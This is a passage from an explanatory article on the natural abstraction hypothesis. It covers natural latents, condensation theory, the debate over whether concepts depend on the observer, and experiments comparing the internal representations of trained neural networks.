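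- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. The error, ε_med, is a limit on I(X₁;X₂|Λ).
- Redundancy: either part alone determines Λ. The error, ε_red, is a limit on H(Λ|X₁) and on H(Λ|X₂).

The temperature of a gas is the standard example. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals it, and distant chunks are otherwise unrelated.

The first theorem compares a latent Λ that satisfies mediation with a latent Λ′ that satisfies redundancy. For two parts,

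H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

So Λ nearly determines Λ′ when the errors are small. Suppose someone knows Λ but is still uncertain about Λ′. Learning X₁ would remove all but ε_red of that uncertainty. X₂ also nearly determines Λ′, so X₁ and X₂ share whatever X₁ reveals about Λ′, up to another ε_red. But once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ share at most ε_med of information.

Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The flips are exactly independent given the bias, so the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

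The second theorem, the main one, assumes that Alice and Bob agree about X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent makes the two parts independent. Alice then has her guarantee, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if her latent is natural. The "if" follows from the first theorem. For the "only if", Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each makes the two parts independent. Alice's latent must then be computable from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition. It also follows that two natural latents over the same parts determine each other.

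This meets two of the objections from 2023, because the paper proves its theorems and they apply to finite systems with stated errors. The objection about the choice of variables remains, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents agree on how to divide what they observe. That choice matters for the two particles from earlier. If the variables are the positions X₁ and X₂, an exact natural latent would have to be both a function of X₁ and a function of X₂. At a correlation of 0.8 only a constant is both, and a constant leaves the positions correlated, so no exact natural latent exists. A constant is a natural latent if the variables are instead centre of mass and separation, though it carries no information. In a milder example from the paper, the bias of a die is a much better natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls than over 1,000 single rolls, because the error bound grows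 with the number of parts.

The encoding objection also still applies, because the theorems allow any function, including one that would take longer than the age of the universe to compute, and the paper claims only that translation is possible "in principle". It is also unclear whether ordinary concepts meet the theorems' conditions. The paper gives intuitive examples involving a gas and a die, reports no experiments on human or machine concepts, and argues only informally that trained systems will tend to find natural latents.

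The guarantee assumes that agents make the same predictions, but real agents rarely agree exactly. People keep the same concept of water when they learn that it is H₂O, as a commenter on a related post observed, even though the discovery changes their predictions. Wentworth had already reported in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that the guarantee can fail when the agents' predictions differ very slightly, even though it tolerates small errors in the two conditions. The post also gives a partial remedy, a latent built by resampling each part given the others, which handles the counterexample.

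It is also unclear how often natural latents exist. Earlier versions of the theory allowed "stochastic" latents, which are partly random even when all the parts are known. In the post that introduced the 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell said they had dropped these after proving that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too. Other researchers then found an error in a result behind this proof, and Wentworth and Lorell began work on a replacement. The paper's theorems do not depend on this proof, but without it they may apply to fewer systems.

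### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, has similar aims but deals with many concepts at once. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains it with the example of an information desk where clerks use notebooks to answer questions. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps with. When a visitor asks several questions, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, and the goal is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. The library that does this best puts material that several questions need in shared notebooks and never makes a clerk fetch anything irrelevant.

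Kirchner gives a small example in *Elementary condensation* (2026). A fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two from that topic. Stored separately, each word takes two bits, so a question about two words requires four bits. Together the two words contain only three bits of information, because they share the topic. Storing the topic once, with a tag for all three words, reduces the number of bits required to three. Eisenstat proved that any two sets of latents will approximately correspond if both come close enough to the minimum number of bits for every possible question.

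Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, showed that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's. A natural latent is a single variable, while a condensation has separate latents for separate groups of observations. This is the first real progress on claim 1b, since the theory at least makes it possible to state that a system has several distinct concepts and to specify when two agents will divide them the same way. The agreement is looser than a perfect match, because each latent in one system is a function of the corresponding latent in the other together with the broader latents above it.

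Demski lists several limits of condensation. It accounts for the effort of fetching information but not the effort of computing with it, so the encoding objection applies here too. Some systems have no condensation that is even approximately perfect. Dividing observations into variables also already imposes a conceptual frame on them; the reviewers made the same point about the particles.

Eisenstat considers his conditions too strict. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), he asks for examples less artificial than his sums of dice rolls, and describes a picture of a tree. The theory works best when the tree is so much larger than a branch that one can infer the tree's overall shape without looking at that branch. Many real scenes have no such difference in scale. In a random walk, two reasonable sets of latents can fail to match one to one, with each latent in one set depending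 on a few in the other. This correspondence is weaker than the discreteness that claim 1b needs.

Kirchner's experiment is the closest to the MNIST proposal. He computed the condensation cost of features from small language models, including GPT-2 small, using two extraction methods: a sparse autoencoder, which finds features of which only a few are active at a time, and principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. The autoencoder did better on artificial data with seven planted concepts, getting 86% of the way to the best possible score. It also did better, by a smaller margin, on the openings of children's stories. Principal component analysis did better when the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first, because the autoencoder used its few features for single words.

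These results show that the cost can distinguish better features from worse ones. Kirchner stressed that he had not tested the agreement theorem, and suggested doing so by training two autoencoders from different random starts and comparing their concepts. Neither method found anything useful in random passages from the web. He attributed this to his choice of word positions as the variables, and thought grammatical units might work better.

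### Jenner's later view of the review

In a later comment, Jenner stood by the critiques and was still proud of the division into claims, but he was less sure that the review had much effect. He somewhat regretted that it hadn't conveyed the overall disagreement more sharply. He and Wentworth had seemed to agree on most points in the comments, yet he found Wentworth's writing about the agenda "wildly more optimistic" than his own views. The review was partly meant to correct some junior researchers' rosy picture of the agenda, and Jenner thought people were now discussing natural abstractions much less. The 2025 *Shallow review of technical AI safety*, a survey of the field, estimated that the equivalent of one to ten people worked on them full time. Jenner guessed that Wentworth was writing less on the subject and no longer mentoring in MATS, a training programme for new researchers, and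 that other research directions had drawn people's interest. He also thought many might have become more pessimistic about the agenda without announcing it.

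## Do abstractions depend on the observer? The dispute from 2024 to 2026

The theory of natural latents assumes that agents agree on what they observe. Observers with other senses or goals might make different observations and form different concepts. In February 2024, the alignment researcher Martín Soto published a conversation in which he and Wentworth discussed this possibility using Wentworth's standard example, a gas in a box.

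### Soto's gas

A gas can be in an enormous number of microstates, each of which specifies the position and velocity of every particle. Measuring the pressure sorts these microstates into groups, one for each value. Soto imagined an agent that cares only about which half of the box one particle is in. The particle is equally likely to be in either half whatever the pressure, so measuring the pressure gives the agent no information about what it wants to know. Pressure seems to be a good summary only for agents with certain interests.

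Wentworth replied that agents cannot freely choose what to track, because chaos amplifies small measurement errors until the details become unpredictable. Suppose that each collision multiplies the uncertainty about the particle's position by ten. Predicting the position twenty collisions ahead then takes twenty extra decimal places in the first measurement. Without that precision, an observer who cares about the particle is still left with only the pressure, volume and temperature.

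Soto pointed out that this answer still depends on the observer. Pressure, volume and temperature are natural because they contain almost everything useful that an agent's senses can detect about the gas. An agent with different senses might need different summaries. Wentworth agreed, replying, "Yup, that all sounds right." The concession matters little for the gas, because an instrument ten times as precise lets an agent predict only one more collision. It could matter more elsewhere, because a somewhat better sense of smell can reveal a whole category of facts, such as who walked past an hour ago.

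Soto then raised a problem for Wentworth's hope of directing an AI at a human concept found inside it. If the AI had developed a goal about some obscure molecular pattern, its concepts might have changed to fit that goal, and researchers might not understand them. Wentworth answered that some goals reward general intelligence. He compared them to a game in which players don't learn how to win until late. Until then, they do best to gather resources, information and general-purpose tools, which requires concepts that are useful for almost any goal. An agent shaped by such goals will know many natural abstractions and be able to learn others when it needs them. Wentworth thinks this is true of humans too, so he could probably understand the molecular pattern once he paid attention to it.

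Soto found this plausible. People cannot see infrared, but they build thermal cameras and then think about heat almost as easily as if they could see it. Agents that keep extending their senses may end up with similar concepts wherever they started. But he wanted quantitative arguments for how similar those concepts would be. One could define a natural abstraction as a summary that works well for most observers on average, but this definition would be of little use if observers differed greatly.

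One commenter thought Soto understated the world's influence. Minds depend on their senses, but the world still limits which maps of it work. The commenter borrowed an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the "center point of America", with half the population on either side. Hardly any mind would come up with this concept, whereas nearly anything that tried to model the world would come up with pressure. The commenter suspected that natural concepts pick out the parts of the world with unusually far-reaching effects. Soto replied that nobody denied the world's influence, but two very different maps could both work well in the same world, and it takes further argument to show that ours is not like that. He also thought that what counts as "far-reaching" depends on the observer. For any variable, one can construct as many quantities that it affects as for any other, so someone has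 to decide which effects count.

Another commenter objected that Wentworth had conflated forming a concept from one's own observations with understanding a concept that another agent has formed. The other agent's concept may rest on layers of other concepts that the learner lacks. This difficulty doesn't appear in the gas example because a gas has only one useful level of description. In a richer world, two agents could be equally able to learn every natural abstraction and still learn different ones, because each has room only for those that help it. This is a serious problem for Wentworth's plan, which requires people to understand the concepts an AI has actually formed.

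### Harwood's pixel game

Alfred Harwood went further in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024). He argued that when two systems share concepts, the reason is almost entirely that the systems themselves are similar. In his view, they need to be similar in four respects:

- Senses: a system with a colour camera may form the concept "blue", but an identical system with a black-and-white camera will not.
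- Environment: someone who has never come across a laptop has no concept of one.
- Constraints: a tarantula could sit through lectures on Bulgarian history and still lack the brain to form the concept "Bulgaria".
- Goals: honeybees recognise the dance that signals nectar 40 metres away, but people have no use for that category and needed years of study to understand it.

Harwood invented a game to isolate the effect of goals. The board has 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white. An agent sees the whole board, moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the pixel under it. After a million steps, the agent receives a score and the board resets at random. An agent with unlimited memory could store a separate instruction for each of the 36 pixels, but an agent whose program has to be short must group them.

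Agent A scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half, which have 18 pixels each. Agent B scores a point for each white pixel on the outer rim, which has 20 pixels, and each black pixel in the inner square, which has 16. The agents are otherwise identical. Harwood expects A to form the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and B to form "rim" and "inner square".

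| | Outer rim | Inner square |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 10 pixels: A wants black, B wants white | 8 pixels: both want black |
| Bottom half | 10 pixels: both want white | 8 pixels: A wants white, B wants black |

The two sets of categories are statistically independent. Eight of the 18 pixels in each half belong to the inner square, so knowing which half a pixel is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim. A board that is perfect for A earns B only 18 of 36 points.

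But if each pixel's starting colour is random and independent of the others, the board contains no redundant information for a natural latent to summarise. The game shows that goals can create categories where the world has none, but not that they can displace categories that already exist in the world, such as the temperature of a gas. One commenter similarly argued that the halves and the rim are features of the scoring rules, not of the board.

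The same commenter proposed putting both agents on one board. They would compete for 18 pixels, and because only the final board counts, B does better if it can predict which pixels A will flip. A sufficiently capable B would therefore learn "top half", although B's score isn't defined in terms of it. This is a good counterexample to Harwood's claim that shared concepts require similar goals. It also suggests that an AI might learn human concepts because it operates among people and has reason to predict them. But B would use "top half" only as part of its model of A. An AI could likewise understand what people mean by "fair" without using the concept in any of its own decisions.

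Some concepts may depend on the observer more than others. The discussion of Harwood's post quotes Yudkowsky, who would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects much larger differences in concepts that partly describe the thinker. For example, an AI might have no concept of "easy to understand", because easiness is not a property of the environment and the AI may have nothing like effort.

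### Could anything falsify the hypothesis?

Harwood warned that adding all four conditions would bring the hypothesis close to what he called the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis, that systems converge if they are identical. If defenders claimed only that some natural abstractions exist, he wanted to know which ones, and he was tempted to offer to design a system that lacked whichever abstraction they named. He was more hopeful about a suggestion from Alex Altair, another researcher, that small changes in goals might change an agent's concepts only slightly, so that very different concepts would require exponentially different goals. This would make the hypothesis a matter of degree, but someone would first have to define distances between goals and between sets of concepts.

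Wentworth accepted only one of the four conditions, that the systems must share most of their environment. He argued that different senses only raise the level of ability that convergence requires; people cannot see radio waves, but came to use the concept as their capabilities grew. He wrote that a failure to converge when constraints and goals differed was "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis. For such a failure to count, however, the systems must have an incentive to develop general-purpose abilities and must actually develop them, which rules out agents A and B.

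Wentworth added that an agent can do without natural abstractions, but only by using far more computation. Simulating everything at the quantum level, for instance, would take exponentially more. He argued that reasoning has to go through the natural abstractions to be both correct and computationally efficient, so nearly all highly capable systems will use them.

Whether this keeps the hypothesis falsifiable depends on how one measures generality. Wentworth also wrote that full generality requires being able to use nearly all the natural abstractions. If that is part of what "general" means, a general agent without them is impossible by definition, and no experiment could count against the hypothesis. A fair test would measure capability separately, perhaps by success on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. It would also need a list of the natural abstractions written before anyone looked inside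 the agents, and nobody has such a list.

The phrase "on the fly" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. If a capable agent only has to be able to learn a concept when it becomes useful, an agent that lacks the concept today is not a counterexample. Researchers would have to give the agent a reason to learn the concept and measure how many examples and how much computation it needed. If it learned some of the listed concepts no faster than arbitrary ones, that would be evidence against Wentworth's claim.

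His prediction about weaker agents is easier to test. He expects them to use different subsets of one discrete set of abstractions rather than a continuum. Researchers could gradually change the goals across a series of small networks. If the networks' concepts changed just as gradually, like the mixtures of speed and temperature in the gear example, that would count against the prediction without requiring an argument about generality. The prediction depends on the discreteness subclaim, which had the weakest support in the 2023 review.

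### Starting from dogs

In March 2024 Wentworth and Lorell published a non-technical introduction to natural latents that used dogs as an example. Either of two large random groups of dogs reveals the general properties of dogs, and the groups are roughly independent given those properties, so the properties are a natural latent. A commenter objected that forming the groups requires already knowing which animals are dogs. The theory might then start from a human concept and work backwards to justify it, a worry Soares also had about windows.

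Wentworth compared the problem to clustering, in which an algorithm works out the groups and their properties together. Suppose six animals weigh 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13 kilograms, and the algorithm starts with a poor guess that they belong to two kinds with average weights of 1 and 2. Assigning each animal to the nearer average puts the lightest alone and the other five together, which changes the averages to 1 and 8.2. Repeating the step gives two groups of three, with averages of 2 and 12, and further repetition changes nothing. The groups and their averages define each other, but the algorithm did not need to be given the groups in advance.

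The commenter replied that this only moves the problem from the choice of objects to the choice of properties, since someone still decided to record weight. If the same animals, in order of weight, had fur-darkness scores of 1, 11, 2, 12, 3 and 13, clustering by fur would put the first, third and fifth animals together. Wentworth granted that the choice of properties is a separate problem, but expects most reasonable choices to give the same clusters. This empirical claim is plausible for dogs, which differ from cats in thousands of ways at once, but much less plausible for "justice", where people disagree about which properties matter.

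The commenter preferred theories that begin with the world, such as thermodynamics, which started from the observation that heat moves things and arrived at its macroscopic variables later. The commenter also suspected that usefulness matters more than prediction. For example, pushing one tooth of a gear turns the whole gear, and saying "stop" has an effect because other minds respond to it. But a definition based on usefulness would again raise Soto's question of whose uses count.

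### Choices in physics

Margot Stakenborg, whose background is in physics, chemistry and the philosophy of physics, argued in a later essay that even the abstractions of thermodynamics do not come purely from the world. She disputed Wentworth's 2025 statement that "it is a property of the physical gas" that energy, particle number and volume summarise everything usable for prediction, whoever is observing. If observer-independence fails for a gas, she argued, it is hard to see how it could hold in general.

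Her main evidence is entropy. Physicists calculate the entropy of a gas by counting the microstates that fit a macroscopic description. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many microstates, and physicists must first divide the possibilities into small cells and count those instead. Nothing in classical physics fixes the size of the cells. If physicists track the exact probability distribution over microstates, entropy never increases. It increases only after someone has grouped the microstates. She also noted that a gas of molecules and a gas of light both have temperatures, although no single microscopic property is the temperature in both.

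The size of the cells matters little. A gas of N particles needs 6N numbers to describe it, so halving the width of the cells in every direction multiplies their number by 2⁶ᴺ. This adds the same amount, 6N·k·ln 2, to the entropy of every macroscopic state, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Predictions depend only on the differences in entropy between states, which stay the same. Wentworth can also reply that his example relies on conserved quantities, not entropy, and the energy of an isolated gas stays constant however anyone draws the cells. The fact that light also has a temperature is compatible with his view, since a summary can be useful in many systems without having the same microscopic basis in each.

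The choice of timescale is harder to dismiss. In a cold mixture of hydrogen and oxygen, the number of molecules of each gas is effectively fixed for years, so any good summary includes both numbers. Over a long enough period, the gases react and the numbers change. An observer interested in the next hour therefore needs different variables from one interested in the distant future. Physics determines the right variables only once the observer has chosen a timescale.

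### Shared data

Stakenborg accepts that AI systems are converging, but thinks there is a simpler explanation than the structure of reality. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Stakenborg answered that the data are not independent. People photograph things they find interesting, using cameras built for the light humans can see, and they write about the same things. A vision model and a language model may both learn about cars because people photograph and discuss them. Similar architectures and training methods would make the models even more alike.

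She argues that adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the data but not remove the human choices behind it. She also doubts that all scales of description fit together, because physics itself uses different theories at different scales and the limits that connect them are often not smooth. Models trained only on quantum simulations or cosmological data might converge on something quite different from human categories. Human concepts would still be useful for understanding today's AI systems, but only because of how companies train them, which could change.

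A commenter who had trained small networks to learn which items occur close together in time thought both sides were partly wrong. One network memorised its text and reached 97% accuracy in training, but nothing it learned transferred to new material. The same architecture, given too much text to memorise, reached only 42.75% but formed concepts that applied to novels it had never seen. This fits Harwood's point about constraints. Other results support the opposing side. Shuffling the order of events removed 95% of the signal, so the network had learned something about sequence, and the method also worked on gene-expression data. These results are evidence that both kinds of data have real structure, but not that two different networks would divide it into the same concepts.

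### Experiments on trained networks

Researchers usually compare two networks by giving both the same inputs and recording the list of numbers, or representation, that each network produces for each input. They then check whether inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other. For example, if six of a dog picture's ten nearest neighbours in one network are also among its ten nearest in the other, the overlap for that picture is 0.6.

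These scores cannot show whether the networks have the same concepts. Suppose one network stores a gear's speed ω and temperature T, and another stores the mixtures (ω + T)/√2 and (T − ω)/√2. The second representation is a rotation of the first, so the distances between gears are the same in both and the networks get a perfect score. But the second network has no separate number for speed.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, came close to running Harwood's pixel game on real networks. They made images that each combined a shape, a digit and a colour, then trained pairs of networks on the same images while varying what each network had to identify. The tasks ranged from one network naming the 8 shapes and the other the 10 digits, to both learning all 800 combinations. In separate experiments, they varied the proportion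 of training examples that two networks shared, using ten pairs with different random starts for each image dataset and six for text.

Both kinds of overlap correlated with greater similarity in nearly all the models and datasets, and the combination had the strongest effect. This supports Harwood's view on goals and Stakenborg's on data. But the models were small image classifiers, image generators and language models, so Wentworth could say that they lacked the generality his hypothesis requires. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work in which networks trained on separate samples of the same kind of data, such as faces, still became similar, so similarity doesn't require shared training examples.

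Chemistry offers a better test of whether convergence depends on human photographs and prose. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. Models that took molecules as strings of characters had representations similar to those of models that took them as atoms in three-dimensional space, and the similarity was greater than earlier work had found between vision and language models. The better a model predicted a material's energy, the more its representations resembled those of the best model. The representations needed only about five dimensions for one set of small molecules and about ten for more varied sets, with fairly little difference between architectures.

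This is the best evidence here for shared physical structure, because models that predicted better also agreed more closely, and the structure of molecules is not a human convention. But much of the training data came from simulations that people designed, and the models' representations depended more on their training data than on their architecture. The representations of a model trained on small molecules were far from those of a very similar model trained on materials. For structures very different from those in training, nearly all the models produced representations that contained little information. By some measures, the models agreed more closely on these structures than on familiar ones, because they had all lost the same details. Agreement alone is therefore weak evidence that models have found something real.

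The training method can also produce agreement. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) studies simplified networks without the usual nonlinear steps. Two such networks can solve the same task with many different internal representations, but the standard training algorithm finds only solutions in which their representations match. This supports Stakenborg's point about shared training methods, at least for these simple networks. The paper also cites an earlier finding that networks trained on unrelated data do not align at all. Wentworth would expect that too, since his hypothesis requires a shared environment.

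*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, November 2026) returned to vision and language. More capable language models still agreed more with vision models, provided the image captions were clean and informative. Models trained separately on images and on text sometimes agreed more than models deliberately trained to match the two. But a vision model and a language model remained far less similar than two vision models or two language models. Soto's argument about senses would predict that gap. The rising trend fits both other explanations, because a better caption contains more information about the scene and also more of what a person chose to notice in it.
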